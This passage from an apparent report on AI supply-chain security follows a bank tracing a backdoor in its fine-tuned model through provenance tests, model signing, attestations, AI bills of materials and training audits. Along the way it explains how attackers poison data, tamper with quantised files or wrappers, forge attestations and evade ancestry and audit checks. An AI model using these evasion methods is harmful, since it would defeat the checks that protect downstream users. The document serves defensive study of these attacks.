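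In one of the two campaigns, someone uploaded models and later activated the attack by updating them under the same names, on the day of the scan. Firms that downloaded a model the day before and the day after the update would have had different files but recorded the same name.

A name is therefore not enough to identify a model. Hugging Face gives every update its own identifier, which software can use to request that version, so a firm can record exactly what it downloaded with almost no effort. Each version should also be a separate point in the lineage graph. Otherwise an investigator who learns that a repository was malicious can't tell which of its descendants came from the harmless version.

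### Comparing a suspect with its supposed parent

If nobody signed a statement of what a model was made from, an outsider has to work it out from the model itself. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, devised a test that needs only the ability to send prompts and read the replies. It relies on the fact that fine-tuning usually changes a model far less than training a new one from scratch would. It works as follows:

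1. The tester draws a large number of short random prompts and avoids any with an obvious continuation. "To be or not to" would be useless, because nearly every model continues with "be".
2. The tester gives the same prompts to the suspect, to the suspected parent and to a set of control models that cannot be its ancestors, and notes each model's most likely next token.
3. The tester counts how often the suspect's token matches the parent's, and how often it matches each control's.
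4. For each control, the tester checks whether the parent's match rate is higher by more than chance would explain. The verdict is "derived" only if the parent beats every control.

Testers need the controls because no fixed percentage of agreement between two models proves that one descends from the other. Two unrelated models may agree on half of all prompts just because both have learned English.

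Suppose the bank suspects a certain base model and tries 1,000 prompts. The bank's model matches the suspected parent on 620 of them and the best control on 540. A standard test for comparing two proportions divides the gap by the amount it would typically vary by luck:

z = (0.62 − 0.54) / √(2 × 0.58 × 0.42 / 1000) ≈ 3.6

Here 0.58 is the average of the two match rates. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large in the parent's favour would occur about 15 times in 100,000 (p = 0.00015).

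The bank would run this comparison for every control, and the more comparisons it makes, the more likely it is that one succeeds by luck. Nikolić and colleagues correct for this with the Holm–Bonferroni method. With ten controls, the tester sorts the ten p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on up to the largest, which only has to be below 0.05. In the example, the largest p-value comes from the best control and is below even the strictest threshold of 0.005, so all ten comparisons succeed. The correction is stricter than necessary here, because the parent has to beat every control and one comparison succeeding by luck cannot produce a false verdict. The correction matters more when the tester has no particular parent in mind and picks the closest of many candidates.

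The z of 3.6 comes from a formula that treats the 620 and the 540 as results from two separate sets of prompts, but all the models answered the same thousand. A paired test accounts for this by counting only the prompts where either the parent or the control matches the suspect, but not both, because the other prompts don't show which of them is closer. If both match on 440 prompts, the parent alone matches on 180 and the control alone on 100, so z = (180 − 100) / √(180 + 100) ≈ 4.8. If both matched on only 335 prompts, which is about what independence would produce, z would be 3.6 again. At the smallest possible overlap, 160 prompts, it would be 2.8. Models tend to agree on the same easy prompts, so the simple formula probably understates the evidence.

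Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on two collections totalling over 600 models, from 30 million to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the parents the test identified were real (precision), and it found 80–90% of the real derivatives (recall).

Between one in twenty and one in ten claims of descent were wrong, even with a p-value of 0.00015. The p-value only concerns whether the suspect agrees with one model more than with another. Descent is the usual reason for that, but two models trained on similar data can also agree unusually often. On the harder collection, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%, because the larger sample also picked up faint resemblances between unrelated models.

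The results also depend heavily on the controls. When the researchers kept only four, chosen at random, precision fell to 55% on one collection and below 10% on the other. To test a customer-service model fairly, the bank would need other customer-service models among its controls, or it could mistake language common in customer service for a sign of shared ancestry. The researchers did not test the method against anyone who was trying to hide a model's origin.

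### Tests that use other evidence

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, are sceptical of comparing outputs because they found that independently trained models can behave more like each other than like their own derivatives. Their alternative uses the order of the data in the developer's training run.

Language models retain recent training examples slightly better than early ones, and some of that difference survives fine-tuning. The tester takes a sample of the original training examples, measures how probable the suspect model finds each one, and checks whether examples from later in the training run tend to get higher probabilities. Because the developer shuffled the data at random, a model with no connection to that run could show such a trend only by luck. The tester can calculate the probability of this exactly,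 without any control models.

The trend is tiny, with a correlation usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. The evidence grows roughly as ρ√n, where ρ is the correlation and n is the number of examples. With ρ = 0.01, a thousand examples give 0.3, which is indistinguishable from chance. A million give 10, which would happen by chance about once in 10²³ tries.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tunes of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo, and got p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less in all but six cases. Three of the weakest results came from models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers take this to mean that escaping detection makes a model worse. That is encouraging, but as far as anyone knows the people who made those models weren't trying to escape detection. The test also exposed an apparent mistake in the documentation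 of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model that many researchers use. According to the documentation, it had trained on a version of the data without duplicates, but the order in which it had memorised text fitted the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

The main obstacle is that the tester needs the training order, which developers often don't keep and rarely publish. A developer that has it can run the test privately, or disclose the order of one harmless part of the training data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so outsiders can check the result.

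A version of the test needs only text that the suspect has already produced. Without retraining, the developer needs several hundred thousand tokens of it. If the developer repeats the last part of training on reshuffled data for comparison, a few hundred tokens can be enough. In small-scale experiments, though, this version lost its power once the model had been fine-tuned on a number of documents equal to 1% of those in its original training.

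Zhang and colleagues' Stemma requires much less from the suspect model, which only has to answer questions in text. It looks for shared mistakes, as a teacher might catch two pupils copying because they made the same odd errors. The tester picks public exam questions that the source model consistently gets wrong, with a clear preference for one wrong option, and that an unrelated model seldom gets wrong in the same way. The tester then gives the suspect 40 of these questions, with the options in four different orders, and counts how often it picks the source model's preferred wrong answer. Choosing the questions requires the source model's internal scores for each option.

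In a trial on 770 pairs of models, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs at a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of the unrelated ones. Its AUC was 0.967. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair, and chance would give 0.5. The next-token test of Nikolić and colleagues had an AUC of 0.556 in the same trial.

That comparison is less one-sided than it looks, because many of the suspects were chat models, whose software wraps each question in extra text, while the base models received the bare prompt. When Zhang and colleagues gave every model bare prompts, the next-token test reached 0.988 and Stemma 0.965, although Stemma still did better when few false alarms were allowed. Stemma looks like the better choice for a model behind a commercial interface, where the tester cannot remove the extra text.

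An investigator who has both sets of weights can compare them directly. The simplest comparison fails if someone has shuffled the neurons inside each layer, which changes the files but not the model's answers. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a comparison that shuffling does not affect. Each layer of a typical language model calculates a correction and adds it to the numbers passing through. The method multiplies together the matrices that calculate this correction to get one square matrix M per layer. Shuffling the neurons changes the separate matrices but leaves M the same.

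Training also produces a similar pattern along the diagonal of M in every such model, related or not, so they remove it:

R = M − (tr(M)/d) × I

Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries of M, d is the number of rows, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For example, if the diagonal of a two-by-two matrix is 5 and 3, they subtract the average, 4, from each entry, which leaves 1 and −1. They then measure the similarity between each adjusted layer in one model and its counterpart in the other, and average the results. A score near 1 means the models share ancestry, and a score near 0 means they don't.

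The method separated related from unrelated models perfectly on two small benchmarks. One benchmark used language models of about 30 million parameters. On it, quantised copies scored 0.999, fine-tuned copies 0.98, and heavily pruned copies, with up to 70% of their weights removed, at least 0.855. Independent models scored about 0.003. Among public models related to Llama 2, a chat version scored 0.995, and CodeLlama, which had extensive further training on code, scored 0.336. Seven unrelated models with nearly the same design all scored below 0.001.

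These gaps are very convincing, but the method can only compare models with the same number of layers and the same width. It also can't show which of two related models came first. A merged model gets an intermediate score because it shares only part of its weights with each parent.

| Test | Needed from the suspected ancestor | Needed from the suspect | Reported accuracy | Distilled models | Resistance to evasion |
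|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token agreement (Nikolić and colleagues) | Replies to prompts, plus control models | Replies to the same prompts | 90–95% precision, 80–90% recall | A close imitation might look related | Unknown |
| Training order (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | Training data in order | Probabilities, or estimates of them from replies | p of about 10⁻⁸ or less in all but six of 40+ cases | Unknown | Three of the weakest results came from damaged models; no deliberate attempts |
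| Shared wrong answers (Zhang and colleagues) | Internal scores for each answer | Text replies to 40 questions in four orders | 87.8% detection at 1% false alarms | Related to the model whose weights they started from | Unknown; an attacker could retrain on the public questions |
| Weight signatures (Thakur and Khoury) | Weights | Weights, in a matching design | Perfect on small benchmarks | Unrelated to the teacher if they started from fresh weights | Unaffected by shuffled neurons; deliberate training can lower the score |

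The last two tests appear to disagree about distilled models because their trials used different kinds. Zhang and colleagues used existing base models that someone had fine-tuned on a teacher's answers, and counted them as relatives of the base. Thakur and Khoury trained their students from fresh weights and counted them as unrelated to the teacher, which is correct as far as weights are concerned. Neither trial shows that a test can identify the teacher.

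All four tests are weakest against evasion. Only Thakur and Khoury reported a deliberate attack. They trained a small network to lower its own score, and it reached the decision threshold with a 1.5% loss in performance. Getting reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12%. If large models behave the same way, an attacker could leave an investigator in doubt with little loss in performance.

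The accuracy figures also come from collections in which related pairs are fairly common, whereas in a real search they are rare. Suppose an investigator screens 10,000 models for 20 hidden descendants of a bad one. At Stemma's rates, the screen would catch about 18 of the 20 and also flag about 100 unrelated models, so only about 15% of the flagged models would be descendants. The screen is still a good first step, since it leaves fewer than 120 models for the investigator to check by their weights. Zhang and colleagues warn against using Stemma as the only basis for an accusation.

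### Proven ancestry and inherited harm

Even if comparing the weights shows beyond reasonable doubt that the bank's model descends from a particular base model, the bank still doesn't know where the backdoor came from. The base model may have been clean, and someone may have planted the odd phrase in the customer-service dialogues afterwards. Or the base model may have had a backdoor that fine-tuning erased, in which case the bank's problem has some other cause. Popular base models have thousands of descendants, and nearly all would pass the same ancestry test without sharing the fault.

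To connect the harm to the ancestor, the bank has to test the ancestor for it. It could give invoices with the odd phrase to the exact version of the base model that the fine-tuning firm used, then to the firm's full-precision model, then to the quantised file. If the base model already responds to the phrase and unrelated models don't, inheritance is by far the most likely explanation. If the response first appears in the fine-tuning firm's model, the dialogues become the more likely source. The base model now on the hub under that name may not be the one the firm downloaded, which is another reason to record versions.

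If that version is gone, the bank can test its other descendants instead. Suppose, for illustration, that the base model had the backdoor and each later fine-tuning had a 30% chance of erasing it. Three derivatives from unconnected firms would then all be clean only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). If all three are clean, the backdoor probably entered after the base model. A real investigator would have to estimate the erasure rate by planting similar backdoors and measuring how often fine-tuning removes them.

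A base model that passes every test could still have supplied half of a backdoor, which clean data added later would activate. Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can activate a dormant backdoor, but they mixed it with the poisoned data in a single round of training. Whether this also happens when one firm trains on the poisoned data and another later adds the clean data is an open question.

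A negative ancestry test rules out even less. If another company's model wrote the fine-tuning firm's dialogues, that model could have passed a planted behaviour to the bank's model through the text alone. A comparison of the two models' weights would still correctly find them unrelated.

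## Signatures, build attestations and bills of materials

Outsiders have to test a model's ancestry when nobody has left them a signed record of it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for signing models. Leaving a signed record takes little work, because software from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, signs a model with one command and checks it with another.

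### How a developer signs a model

Suppose the developer in the bank's chain signs its base model.

1. The software hashes every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the settings and the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, the manifest.
3. The developer signs the manifest. One signature protects all the files, because changing any of them changes its hash and the manifest no longer matches.
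4. The software saves the manifest and signature in a small separate file, which the developer publishes beside the model.
5. If the developer signs through Sigstore, a free signing service, Sigstore also enters the signature in a public log that people can add to but not delete from.
6. Whoever downloads the model hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest, and checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected signer.

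With Sigstore, developers don't have to guard a secret key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the signer gets a short-lived certificate tied to an identity, such as an email account. An entry in a public log shows that the signature was made while the certificate was valid. Developers can also search the log for signatures that someone else has made in their name. They can use their own keys or company certificates instead, but those signatures may not appear in the public log.

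Step 6 is easy to get wrong because anyone can sign any model with their own account. The software asks the user to name the expected signer, according to its readme, *Model Signing*. In the PoisonGPT demonstration of 2023, researchers altered an open model to repeat a false fact and uploaded it under a publisher's name one letter short of the real one. Google (2023) argued that signatures make such attacks detectable, since the altered model either fails the check or can be traced to whoever signed it. That holds only if users know the real publisher's identity. If they copy the signer's identity from the impostor's page, the check passes, and the signature may be traced to an account the attacker has just opened.

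An attacker can exploit genuine signatures too. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, points out that every model a developer has signed will pass a check for that developer's signature. Someone who controls the storage could therefore swap in an old version with a known fault. The remedy is to check the model's name and version as well as the signer. The same attacker could also delete the signature file, so the checking software has to refuse unsigned models rather than let them through with a warning.

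### The bank's file is not the one the developer signed

In the bank's chain, the developer signs the base model and the fine-tuning firm signs the fine-tuned model. The repackager then rounds the weights, which changes the hash of every weight file, so neither signature covers the result. The repackager can sign its own file, but that signature would be equally valid if the repackager had planted a backdoor while rounding.

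An outsider could in principle redo the quantisation and compare hashes, as Cesarano and Monperrus proposed for this step. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether publishers disclose enough to do this. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantised models that people run on their own machines. Two had no usable model file, and none of the other 198 recorded everything an outsider would need to redo the quantisation and compare hashes.

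The main obstacle was that all 198 lacked a full record of the build environment, meaning the version of the quantisation software, the compiler that built it and the type of processor. Nineteen gave the software version on their pages, and none gave the compiler or processor. GGUF has no field for this information, so a score of zero was almost inevitable, as Liu and Tsai acknowledge. The source material was less of an obstacle, since by Liu and Tsai's more generous count the full-precision weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of the 198.

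They also tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories whose publisher shares much more than most. Using only the information on the models' pages, they reproduced one. With two further facts, they reproduced seven on an x86 processor, the type in most servers, and five on an Arm processor, the type in recent Macs.

The two missing facts were which parts of the model the publisher had kept at higher precision and a compiler setting that controls how the software calculates a × b + c. Some builds round once, at the end, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With three significant digits, 1.11 × 1.11 + 0.004 is 1.2361, which rounds to 1.24. If the software rounds the product to 1.23 first, the sum is 1.234, which rounds to 1.23. During quantisation, such a difference can change the scale chosen for a group of weights, and so change what the file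 stores. When Liu and Tsai set the compiler to round twice everywhere, the file types they compared were identical on both kinds of processor at the release they studied most closely. The model's perplexity rose by 0.06%, which is within the measurement error.

The eighth file didn't match under any of the six configurations they tried. They also couldn't exactly regenerate the calibration data, which records how much each weight matters when the model runs on sample text. Starting from the same text, they got values that typically differed from the published ones by about 5 parts in 100,000, which was enough to change 141 of the quantised model's 335 tables of numbers. A repackager therefore has to publish its calibration file as well as the text it came from.

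Accepting a near match because honest rebuilds can differ lets an attacker hide changes among the differences. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Liu and Tsai estimated that about two million small, randomly placed changes could pass as ordinary variation. A few well-chosen changes are more dangerous. By slightly adjusting the numbers for a single token, they made the model answer that the opposite of hot is hot, and none of their three statistical checks detected the change. The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried.

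Recomputing only a random part of the file doesn't save much either, because a small sample can miss a few altered blocks, just as an auditor who reads a small sample of documents can miss a few poisoned ones. If the attacker has altered ten blocks of weights, recomputing 1% of the file gives about a 10% chance of catching at least one. For a 95% chance, the verifier has to recompute 26% of the file, or 95% of it if only one block was altered.

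Liu and Tsai propose that the repackager sign a list of everything that went into the quantisation: the hash of the source weights, the precision of each part, the calibration file, the build environment, and extras such as the tokeniser. Independent parties would repeat the quantisation and post the results in a public log, where the bank could read them. This looks practical for new files if someone is willing to do the rebuilding. It would not catch a full-precision model that an attacker had designed to misbehave after quantisation, because a faithful rebuild would reproduce that behaviour exactly.

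### Templates and settings outside the signature

A model usually comes with other files that affect what users see, such as wrapper code that builds the prompt and formats the answer, and a metadata file that holds settings. If the developer signs only the weights, anyone who redistributes the model can change the other files without invalidating the signature.

Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, built an attack that exploits this gap. They hid a harmless-looking phrase in the wrapper and put two codes in the metadata, one computed from the phrase with a secret key and the other from the wrapper's text. When the wrapper runs, it recomputes both codes and alters the model's answer before the user sees it only if they match those in the metadata. A reviewer who reads only the wrapper or only the metadata has little reason to suspect an attack.

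Arif and colleagues tested the attack on fifteen models with harmless changes, such as adding a banner to the answer. In their main trial of five models, the change appeared 91–100% of the time with no defence. When the weights were signed but the wrapper and metadata were not, it still appeared 75–82% of the time. This drop is odd, because this kind of signing never examines the wrapper. They attribute rates below 100% to how outputs were displayed, parsed or filtered. The attack requires the secret key to be on the victim's machine, and they don't explain how an outside attacker would get it there.

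Arif and colleagues concede that signing the whole bundle, including the wrapper and metadata, blocks the attack. The OpenSSF format is designed for this, since its manifest can list every file in the folder. The bank still has to check the whole folder and confirm that the original developer signed it, because an attacker can sign a tampered bundle too. It should also review which files the check skips, because those can change without being detected. IBM's instructions for verifying its Granite models, for example, skip two items that the version-control software Git uses for bookkeeping, which is harmless. No model signature covers the prompt that the bank writes or the tool descriptions that arrive while the agent runs.

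### Signed statements about how a model was made

A signature on the finished files doesn't show what the fine-tuning firm trained on. To show that, the firm needs an attestation, usually in the format of in-toto, an open standard for signed statements about software. An in-toto statement has a subject, which is the hash of the artefact, and a predicate, which is the claim about it. A model signature, a SLSA record of how the model was built and a bill of materials can all be in-toto statements with different predicates, as the developer ralphbean noted in *OMS model signature and other attestations*. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the manifest in a model signature is already an in-toto statement.

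*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what a training attestation should contain: the datasets and their hashes, the training code, the software environment, the main settings, the hardware, and the start and end times with a hash of the logs. If the fine-tuning firm records the base model's hash as an input and the repackager records the derivative's, the bank can follow the hashes back through the chain, whatever name each firm used for the model. In the earlier calculation, that would raise the chance of an unbroken trail from 0.21 back to about 0.33, but no higher, because some firms keep no usable records.

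A model gathers attestations over its life, and adding a new one would invalidate the original signature if that signature covered every file in the folder. In December 2025, ralphbean proposed that the signing software skip attestation files by default, so that each could carry its own signature.

An attestation can be false even when its signature is genuine, as in Cesarano and Monperrus's hypothetical case of a hijacked training cluster. An intruder who controls the fine-tuning firm's machines could have them hash the clean dialogues, train on a copy with 500 poisoned ones added, and sign a statement that lists the hash of the clean set. Every check the bank can run would pass. Google (2025) recommends signing a model as part of training and verifying it at each later step. This protects the file after signing but assumes that nobody has compromised the training machines.

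SLSA's build levels address part of this. Level 1 requires only that a record of the build exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign the record. Level 3 also requires the service to keep its signing key away from the build steps, so that someone who has tampered with the training script cannot forge the record. None of these levels helps if the intruder controls the build service, but hardware that signs a record of what ran on it makes forgery harder.

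Even a false attestation can help an investigator, because it commits the firm to a specific dataset. Suppose the base model is clean, the derivative has the backdoor, and the dialogues that match the recorded hash show no sign of poisoning. The firm's training machines are then an obvious place to look, though the dialogues could still be the source, since poisoned data can look harmless.

### Bills of materials

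A build attestation describes one step, while a bill of materials lists what is in the whole system. Its two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, were designed for ordinary software and now include fields for models and datasets. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which groups the recommended fields into seven clusters.

| Cluster | What it asks for | Use in tracing the bank's backdoor |
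|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Who wrote the bill, when, with which tool, and the author's signature | Shows who vouches for the rest |
| System-level properties | Components, producer, data flows, outside services | Would list the invoice tool |
| Models | Name, version, producer, hash, training methods, licence, description | Identifies the exact model file and, if the author includes it, the parent |
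| Datasets | Name, hash, origin, processing, sensitivity, licence | Would lead to the customer-service dialogues |
| Infrastructure | Supporting software and hardware | Shows what else might have failed |
| Security properties | Safeguards, certifications, links to known vulnerabilities | Might show that a component was already under suspicion |
| Key performance indicators | Security test results, uptime, response times | Little |

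The clusters add to the fields for ordinary software, which the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners updated in July 2026 in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* describes that document as replacing an American list from 2021.

The data fields cover much of what the bank would need. Dataset provenance includes the contributing organisations, the collection method, the processing and labelling steps and, for synthetic data, the generation method. If another company's model generated the fine-tuning firm's dialogues, the firm should say so here. The fields also include a hash of the dataset, but for a dataset like LAION-5B, the hash covers only the list of image addresses and stays the same when the pictures change. No field records the proportions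 in which a developer mixed its datasets, although the experiments of Clarke and colleagues suggest that these proportions can determine whether a backdoor works.

A model's origin gets less attention. Lineage has no field of its own and appears only as one of the things an author might put in the model's description, with fine-tuning and distillation as examples. A general dependencies field can also show that one component derives from another. An author who doesn't have the model file is supposed to enter its hash as "unknown", and the bank would have to do this for a model it could reach only through another company's interface.

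The guidance is voluntary. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, contrasts it with the binding duties in the European Union's AI Act. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects the list to change as the technology does, according to its *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). The working group acknowledges that a bill of materials is not enough by itself and needs to feed into other tools, such as vulnerability scanners. If the bank learns that a base model is compromised, it can search its bills for that model's hash in seconds, but only if the bills contain the hash and the bank has software to search them.

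### What 97,940 generated bills contained

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tested what such bills would contain if made from public information. They ran every Hugging Face model with more than 100 downloads through a generator from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The generator fills in a CycloneDX bill from a model's page and files. The models' developers did not write or approve the 97,940 resulting bills.

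| Field | Share of bills that had it |
|---|---|
| Fields the format requires | 100% |
| Model name and version | 100% |
| Description of any kind | 99.99% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Training settings | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Description with real content | 0.22% |
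| Intended use | 0% |

The two rows about descriptions show that nearly every bill had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions were more than placeholder text. Software that only checks whether the field is empty would have passed nearly every bill.

The generator gave the bills an average completeness score of 54 out of 100, which overstates how useful they are. Each category of fields earns points in proportion to how much of it is present. On average, the required fields earned 20 points, the metadata 8, the basic facts about the model 16 and the external links 7. The category that covers the model's data, limits and risks, along with technical details such as vocabulary size, earned about 6 of a possible 30. The total was 57 before a penalty for missing fields. More than three-quarters of those 57 points come from the bill's format, its metadata and the basic facts about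 the model, most of which the generator can fill in without the developer's help.

The generator probably caused some of the gaps. It found no statement of intended use in any of the 97,940 models, although model cards commonly have a section for it. Erfan and colleagues warn that the software's limits may affect which fields appear. The figure for datasets is more believable because it varies with other documentation as one would expect, with datasets listed for 65% of models that have a research paper and 35% of those that don't. It is also far higher than the 7.1% that Jewitt and colleagues found across the whole of Hugging Face, probably because the new study left out models with very few downloads.

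A generator can only copy what the uploader wrote. If the repackager omitted the base model or named the wrong one, a bill made from the repackager's page will repeat the error in an official-looking format. Erfan and colleagues describe an alternative, AIBoMGen, which creates and signs the bill during training, when the software can hash the data as the model uses it. The G7 list has a field for the stage at which the bill was generated. An investigator should read that field early, because it helps show whether the rest comes from direct records or from a web page.

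### Checking before a model gets in

These records can protect only those who check them. In March 2026 Tan and colleagues proposed a gate that every model must pass before an organisation trains it further or uses it. The gate first checks for unsafe file formats. It then verifies any signatures and attestations, scans the files for malicious code, and allows the model, blocks it or quarantines it for a person to review. It logs every decision with the evidence. For the most sensitive models, it can also use results from a trial run in an isolated environment.

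A gate is useful because it makes the check routine at a point when the bank can still easily refuse a model. It also gives the bank a record of what it accepted, when and on what evidence, which an investigator would want later. A gate can't detect a subtle backdoor in a properly signed model, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge.

They had not yet tested the proposal, but planned to try it on a compromised software package, malicious files from Hugging Face and models with planted backdoors, and to measure delays, false alarms and the work for human reviewers. Whether anyone adopts it may depend on the reviewers' workload. A bank that quarantined every model without a dataset declaration would hold up about 61% of those in Erfan and colleagues' sample, and staff who had to review that many would soon be approving them without careful checks.

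Signature checks can also run too early to cover the model. Many companies run models on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many machines. Kubernetes can check a program's signature before starting it, but often the model hasn't been downloaded yet. In KServe, a popular system for running models on Kubernetes, a separate component usually downloads the weights after Kubernetes has approved the program. Kliukovkin has proposed that this component check the model's signature. In tests with a 140-gigabyte model, hashing the files during the download added less than 0.1% to a wait of 37 minutes, while hashing them afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes. The tests did not include the time to verify the signature. The proposal was still under review when Kliukovkin described it in July 2026. Red Hat already ships an add-on that verifies signatures on Kubernetes, but administrators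 have to mark the programs it should cover.

More organisations seem to be signing models than checking the signatures. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 and calls itself the first major model hub to do so, but it leaves the checking to customers. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the customer has to look up which version of the model a container uses, download the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate separately, and then run the check. The document's example is a Llama model, which Meta developed. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but the customer has to trust NVIDIA that it matches what Meta released.

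IBM signs its Granite models and also leaves users to check the signatures. OpenSSF describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's model hub, that signs models automatically when developers upload them. This protects a model from changes after the upload, but not between training and upload. When OpenSSF launched its signing software in April 2025, it warned that nothing showed whether the models on Kaggle or Hugging Face were the ones their developers had trained. Signing at the end of training and again at upload would cover both steps.

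It is unclear how widely models are signed on Hugging Face, the source of the bank's model, or at the other large laboratories. Whether a laboratory signs its closed models matters less to customers, who never receive a file to check. The laboratory can sign and verify its own copies internally, but customers who send prompts to an interface must rely on the provider to tell them which model is answering.

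## Proving how a model was trained

The bank wants evidence that its model came from the dialogues and training code that the fine-tuning firm says it used. A signed attestation gives it only the firm's word, and Cesarano and Monperrus note that a matching hash doesn't show whether the procedure in the attestation produced the checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights. The firm could give the bank the dialogues and code to repeat the training, but the dialogues contain personal details and the code is part of what the firm sells. It could instead let an auditor repeat parts of the training, train on a chip that signs a record of what it ran, or supply a mathematical proof that keeps the data hidden.

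### Repeating parts of the training

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) presents a procedure meant to settle disputes over who trained a model, but the same procedure can also check how the model was trained.

1. During training, the firm saves a checkpoint at regular intervals. It also logs the settings, which examples it used at each step, and the hashes of those examples.
2. It encrypts the log so that only the auditor can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. After that, the firm can't change its account.
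3. The auditor checks the starting point. Fresh weights should look like random draws from the distribution the firm named. If the firm started from a base model, that model needs a proof of its own.
4. For each pass through the data, the auditor finds the stretches between checkpoints where the weights moved furthest, asks for the examples used there and checks their hashes.
5. The auditor loads the checkpoint at the start of each of these stretches, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

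On most hardware the two results differ slightly, so the auditor has to allow some error. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, measure it relative to how far the weights moved:

error = ‖Ŵ − W₁‖ / average(‖Ŵ − W₀‖, ‖W₁ − W₀‖)

W₀ is the checkpoint at the start of the stretch, W₁ is the firm's next checkpoint, and Ŵ is the result of the auditor's own run. If both runs moved the weights by about 10 units and ended 0.2 apart, the error is 0.2 / 10, or 0.02. The auditor accepts any error below a limit chosen in advance.

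The auditor sees much of the data and the weights, though the bank sees neither. Suppose the firm makes three passes of 1,000 steps each and saves a checkpoint every 50 steps, and the auditor repeats two of the 20 stretches in each pass. The auditor then sees a tenth of the dialogues in each pass and about 27% of them overall (1 − 0.9³). Saving checkpoints also takes storage, about 810 gigabytes for each copy of a 405-billion-parameter model, or 81 terabytes for a hundred. In *OVIG* (2026), a similar scheme, spacing checkpoints further apart saves storage but makes each check less precise.

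Jia and colleagues assumed that a cheat would want to use less computation than honest training requires. That makes sense for someone claiming a stolen model, but a firm hiding poisoned data might be willing to use more. Later studies, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), also found ways to fake a log that passes the checks. Choi and colleagues responded by removing choices that a forger needs. They have the firm compute its random seed from the hashes of all its training examples, and the seed determines the order of the examples and any random starting weights. Changing one character of one dialogue changes the seed, and with it the order and any random starting weights, so the firm can't design examples to move the weights in a chosen direction at a given step.

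They also added a test that takes little compute and relies on the way a model's memory of training examples fades as training continues, which Kuditipudi and colleagues later used to test ancestry. Each checkpoint should show a jump in memory of the examples the firm says it used just before. In experiments with GPT-2 (124 million parameters), the test exposed spliced training runs, invented checkpoints and skipped data. With only 1% of the examples tested, the new checks took about 1.3% of the compute used for training.

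Repeating the training can reveal hidden extra data, which the memory test can't do because the auditor doesn't have the hidden examples to test. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to the data for one stretch of GPT-2's training, the auditor's retrained checkpoint differed from the reported one by noticeably more than hardware differences would explain.

### How much an auditor has to check

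If the firm falsified a fraction f of the stretches and the auditor repeats k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With f = 0.01 and k = 100, that is about 0.63. For a 95% chance, the auditor has to repeat 299 stretches. The formula applies when the auditor might pick the same stretch twice. Choosing 100 different stretches out of 1,000, of which ten are false, raises the chance slightly, to 0.65.

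The firm must not know in advance which stretches the auditor will choose. If the auditor picks those with the largest changes, as Jia and colleagues do, a forger can largely predict which stretches will be checked. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer combines the hashes of each pass's checkpoints into one value and records it on a public ledger. The verifier then draws stretches using a number that did not exist when the value was recorded, such as the hash of the ledger's next block. The trainer can then delete every checkpoint outside the chosen stretches, which saves storage.

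A small amount of poison can still escape detection, because the attacker decides how small f is. The 250 poisoned documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues contained about 420,000 tokens. Each of the 18,000 training steps in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment used 491,520 tokens, so all 250 documents would fit into one step. A checkpoint every 1,000 steps divides the training into 18 stretches, and an auditor who repeats three has a one-in-six chance of including the poisoned one. Even then, the poisoned documents would make up less than 0.1% of that stretch's training data, and their effect could be within the permitted error. It is unclear whether poisoning a single step would create a backdoor, since Souly and colleagues scattered their documents through training. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't catch small additions of data or inserted backdoors.

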